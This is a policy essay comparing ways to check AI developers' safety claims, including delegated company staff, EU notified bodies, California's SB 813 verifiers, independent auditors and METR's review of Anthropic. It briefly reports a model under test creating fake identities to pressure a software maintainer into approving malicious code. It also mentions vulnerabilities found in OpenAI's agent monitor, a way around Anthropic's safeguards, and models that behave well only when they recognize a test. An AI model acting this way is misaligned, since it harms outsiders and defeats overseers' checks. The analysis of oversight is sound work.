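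Hiring an outside reviewer doesn't turn self-testing into delegation either. On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. An auditor under the accord has no official standard to apply and no regulator to report to.

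A government that wanted more than this could choose among several arrangements. The European Union's AI Act uses two of them, depending on the product.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | Who decides | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized company staff, as in an ODA | The company, with the regulator's approval | The company | Potentially everything | The employee, on the regulator's behalf | The company |
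| EU self-assessment | The company | The company | Everything | The company | The company |
| EU notified body | The company, from a list of approved bodies | The company | Technical records, test data and, if necessary, the model | The notified body, in its own name | The company, and sometimes the body if it was negligent |
| Licensed private verifier | The company, from those the government has licensed | The company | Whatever the license terms require | The verifier | Depends on the law, which may protect companies that pass |
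| Independent auditor | Usually the company | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor gives an opinion, and others decide what to do about it | The company, and sometimes the auditor if it was negligent |

### Authorized company staff

An AI regulator could authorize members of a developer's testing team to make official findings, for example that a new model does not significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. These employees know the model best because they can test it during training and see versions that the company never releases. An outsider given the finished model for two weeks may miss something an employee noticed months earlier.

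However, the FAA's predecessors had certified aircraft for about 25 years before they delegated the work to companies, so they could compare a company's judgment with their own. A new AI agency would have no such experience and few written requirements. A unit member can look up in FAA rules and guidance what counts as a catastrophic failure and how rare it has to be. An AI engineer who had to decide how much help with a weapon is "significant" would be writing the rule as well as applying it.

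Another difficulty is that AI developers' employees often own company shares, which could lose value if a finding delays a major model. Boeing's unit members reported undue pressure even though most had much less to gain from a single approval. A regulator could require authorized staff to give up their shares, but the best testers might then refuse the role.

Supporters can reply that delegation could start with easier judgments. Authorized staff could confirm that a test environment has no route to the internet, that the company released the same version it tested, or that a minor update passes the tests the previous version passed. Standards for these tasks are easy to write, and an inspector could recheck a sample. The regulator would make the findings about new dangers itself, at least until it had worked with the company long enough to know whose judgment to trust.

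An official approval can also complicate a lawsuit. In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about a fire on a Boeing 707 that people could not sue the government over alleged negligence in the FAA's approval of the aircraft. If an AI regulator had the same protection, an injured person could sue only the developer, and the developer's lawyers might point to an official finding signed by the developer's own employee.

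### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider will have to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider does this alone. It reviews its own quality management system and technical records, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. Officials can ask for the evidence later, but nobody outside the company has to look at it before the system goes on sale.

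This is cheap and quick, which matters when thousands of small companies sell software for modest purposes, but it leaves the company as the only judge of whether its evidence is good enough. The EU relies on the threat of fines and on later inspections, so the arrangement suits harms that appear gradually and that a company can fix. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants harms them, but regulators can discover the pattern and order the company to correct it.

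An outside organization called a notified body assesses some products. Most notified bodies are private testing firms that a national authority has approved. A company selling a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can avoid using a notified body only if it has followed official technical standards. Medical devices and several other kinds of product have their own laws, many of which already require a notified body.

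The notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical records. It can run its own tests, and it can demand access to the model if it has no other way to check compliance. Its certificate lasts up to four years for the uses the Act lists and up to five for products covered by other safety laws. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

Companies choose and pay their notified bodies, and an assessment can mean little if the company is dishonest, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited the factory repeatedly, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of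 women had received PIP implants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of trouble.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. But the stricter system had too little capacity. In 2023, the EU gave the makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates because it feared device shortages. Notified bodies for AI will need specialists, and AI developers can pay those specialists far more.

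The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and notified bodies have no role in approving them. The Act lets the Commission demand access to such a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. This is the closest the EU comes to delegation for the most advanced models, and the Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts. The nonprofit evaluator METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance.

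### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of private firms in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking, and could pay salaries that a government agency could not. Officials would supervise a handful of these regulators and revoke the licenses of those that performed badly.

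Developers might choose the most lenient firm. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government measure results and remove firms that fell short. This could work for frequent harms, such as errors in medical summaries, but not for rare disasters. Suppose one firm's clients cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 company-years, and another firm's clients cause one twice as often. If each firm had 20 clients for 10 years, there would be about a 55% chance that neither group had caused any. In that case, the government could not tell from the results which firm was worse. It would have to recheck samples of the firms' work instead, which would require capable testers of its own.

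California has adopted a version of the idea. As first written, its bill SB 813 would have made a developer immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private organization had certified, and the state's attorney general would have designated those organizations (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May 2025, lawmakers had replaced the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). As it stood in January 2026, the bill would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

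Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, titled "Independent verification organizations," on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces the text). It creates a framework for organizations that assess AI models and systems, and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Nine days later, Newsom ordered the state to put the bill into effect faster, according to its sponsor, Fathom (2026). The state published a plan for its new AI laws in November.

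The early drafts raise the question of what a company gains by passing, which any such law has to answer. If a certificate brings immunity, verifiers are selling legal protection, and their customers will want it as cheaply as possible. The victims of a bad certification would bear the losses. A presumption of reasonable care is milder, but to overcome it an injured patient would need evidence held mostly by the developer. Without any legal benefit, though, few developers might volunteer.

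Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary approach of an early draft, arguing that it would manage risks without heavy-handed regulation. It also warned lawmakers against deciding too soon what the rules should be and who should judge whether companies had made an honest effort. The warning is reasonable because a certificate based on weak tests could protect a careless company in court for years. The law is three months old, so its verifiers have no record to judge.

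### Independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts audit the most advanced AI developers, using deep access to their confidential information. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices.

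The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors need more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels.

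Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, as campaigners often do. Accounting shows that companies can let outsiders examine their secrets, but also how auditors can fail. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board estimated that about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. It tends to select riskier audits, so the share among all audits was probably lower.

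Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and they call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, although the proposed rules would also restrict those organizations.

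The best evidence on how the source of auditors' pay affects their honesty comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one helped. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether an AI model is safe.

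An audit becomes delegation only if a regulator relies on it. Without a regulator, the auditor can publish an unfavorable opinion but can't stop a release or make the company fix anything. The company might still respond, because customers, insurers and investors read such opinions, but it can also decline to renew the auditor's contract.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Some of the most detailed outside reviews so far have taken place at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If a developer's models help it build better models, dangerous abilities may arrive before it has safeguards for them. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR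 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In its main analysis, a combined score from many tests was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

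Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. Redactions had been less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

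Anthropic's reason is plausible, but a regulator could largely solve the problem. The FAA routinely sees manufacturers' trade secrets without publishing them. An AI agency with a legal right to METR's full report could likewise check the reasoning and keep the details confidential. It could also insist that the review keep its original scope. Midway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable.

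METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

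The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the company was to a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The data were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the company's choice of words mattered a great deal. Boeing's hazard ratings for MCAS also depended on uncertain judgments that Boeing made first.

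In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it was not. METR had only about 35 employees, social and financial ties to people connected with Anthropic, and free use of the company's models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Gyges replied that those supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can send METR away at any time.

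Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, but the objection about independence is weaker. METR had already concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a poor survey (METR, 2026). It criticized the company again in November. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Its criticisms suggest that METR's ties did not silence it, though a reviewer with fewer ties might have been harsher. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

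According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools in October 2026, but kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators must be independent of the company, which includes owning none of its shares. Using several evaluators makes the public less dependent on METR's judgment, but Anthropic still chooses all of them.

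Outside reviewers can also find technical faults. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The FAA repeatedly accepted Boeing's corrective actions on removals without making sure they worked, so a regulator would need to check such fixes.

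### Do only companies have the expertise?

The case for using company staff depends partly on the claim that nobody else understands the technology well enough. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, is good evidence against a strong version of this claim. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over one of its simulated company networks from start to finish. The institute had designed the 32-step attack and estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of 10 attempts.

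Government testers have also found weaknesses that developers missed. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had redesigned its safeguards because British and American officials had found a way around them. A company's engineers may overlook such an attack because they know how their system is supposed to work.

An institute that is good at finding dangers may still fail to contain them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account, when the institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access, the model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer outside the test into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

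Hacking is one of the easier abilities to judge, because testers can see whether the model took over the network. It is much harder to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Company researchers can compare versions from different stages of training and may know which data caused a change, while outsiders usually see only what the company shows them. But companies can't reliably tell either, and METR learned a good deal once it could see internal data and question staff. Outside testers therefore seem to lack access more than skill. The British institute relies on companies' cooperation and has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

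### Applying the lessons of the 737 MAX

The inquiries into the 737 MAX suggest five tests for these arrangements. None of the arrangements passes all five today, and there is little evidence about most of them.

**There must be enough supervisors.** The FAA had about 45 people supervising some 1,500 Boeing unit members, which was too few. The United States has no agency with the staff or legal authority to supervise authorized employees at AI developers, so an AI version of the ODA fails this test for now. METR's review took a little over six person-months and focused on a single question. The same team could not also have checked Anthropic's security, its tests for weapons knowledge and every new model. Notified bodies and California's verifiers have not yet shown that they can find enough qualified people, or that officials can supervise them.

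**Direct access to the regulator.** Boeing's unit members knew about problems with MCAS that never reached the FAA. Notified bodies formally meet this test, because they must tell the authorities when they refuse, restrict or withdraw a certificate. A voluntary audit meets it only if the contract or the law lets the auditor take concerns to officials. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full report only in some cases. Authorized employees would need the kind of protected contact with the regulator that Congress required for unit members in 2020. California's SB 53 is a partial model, because it protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

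**Novel features kept by the regulator.** The FAA delegated the plans covering MCAS even though the function was new. EU self-assessment has the same weakness, because a company can assess even an unfamiliar system alone. The rule for biometric systems is better, because a company that departs from official standards must have its system assessed by a notified body. For the most advanced models, a government institute could test for new dangers itself and leave routine checks to others. The British institute has shown that it can test for hacking, but there is less evidence that it can test for other dangers.

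**Review after changes.** Boeing made MCAS more powerful without updating the safety assessment that FAA specialists relied on. The EU's requirement for a new assessment after a substantial change would prevent this in principle, but only if companies recognize which changes are substantial. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, but few auditors have tried this. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. That would have been far too late for a regulator who needed the review to decide whether the models were safe to use.

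**Protection from pressure.** Checkers are poorly protected from pressure whenever the company chooses and pays them, and authorized employees who own shares in the company are in the hardest position. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which helps, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a fee on all developers and recheck some of their work. This design has stronger evidence than any of the others, thanks to the Gujarat experiment, but nobody has yet tried it on an AI company.
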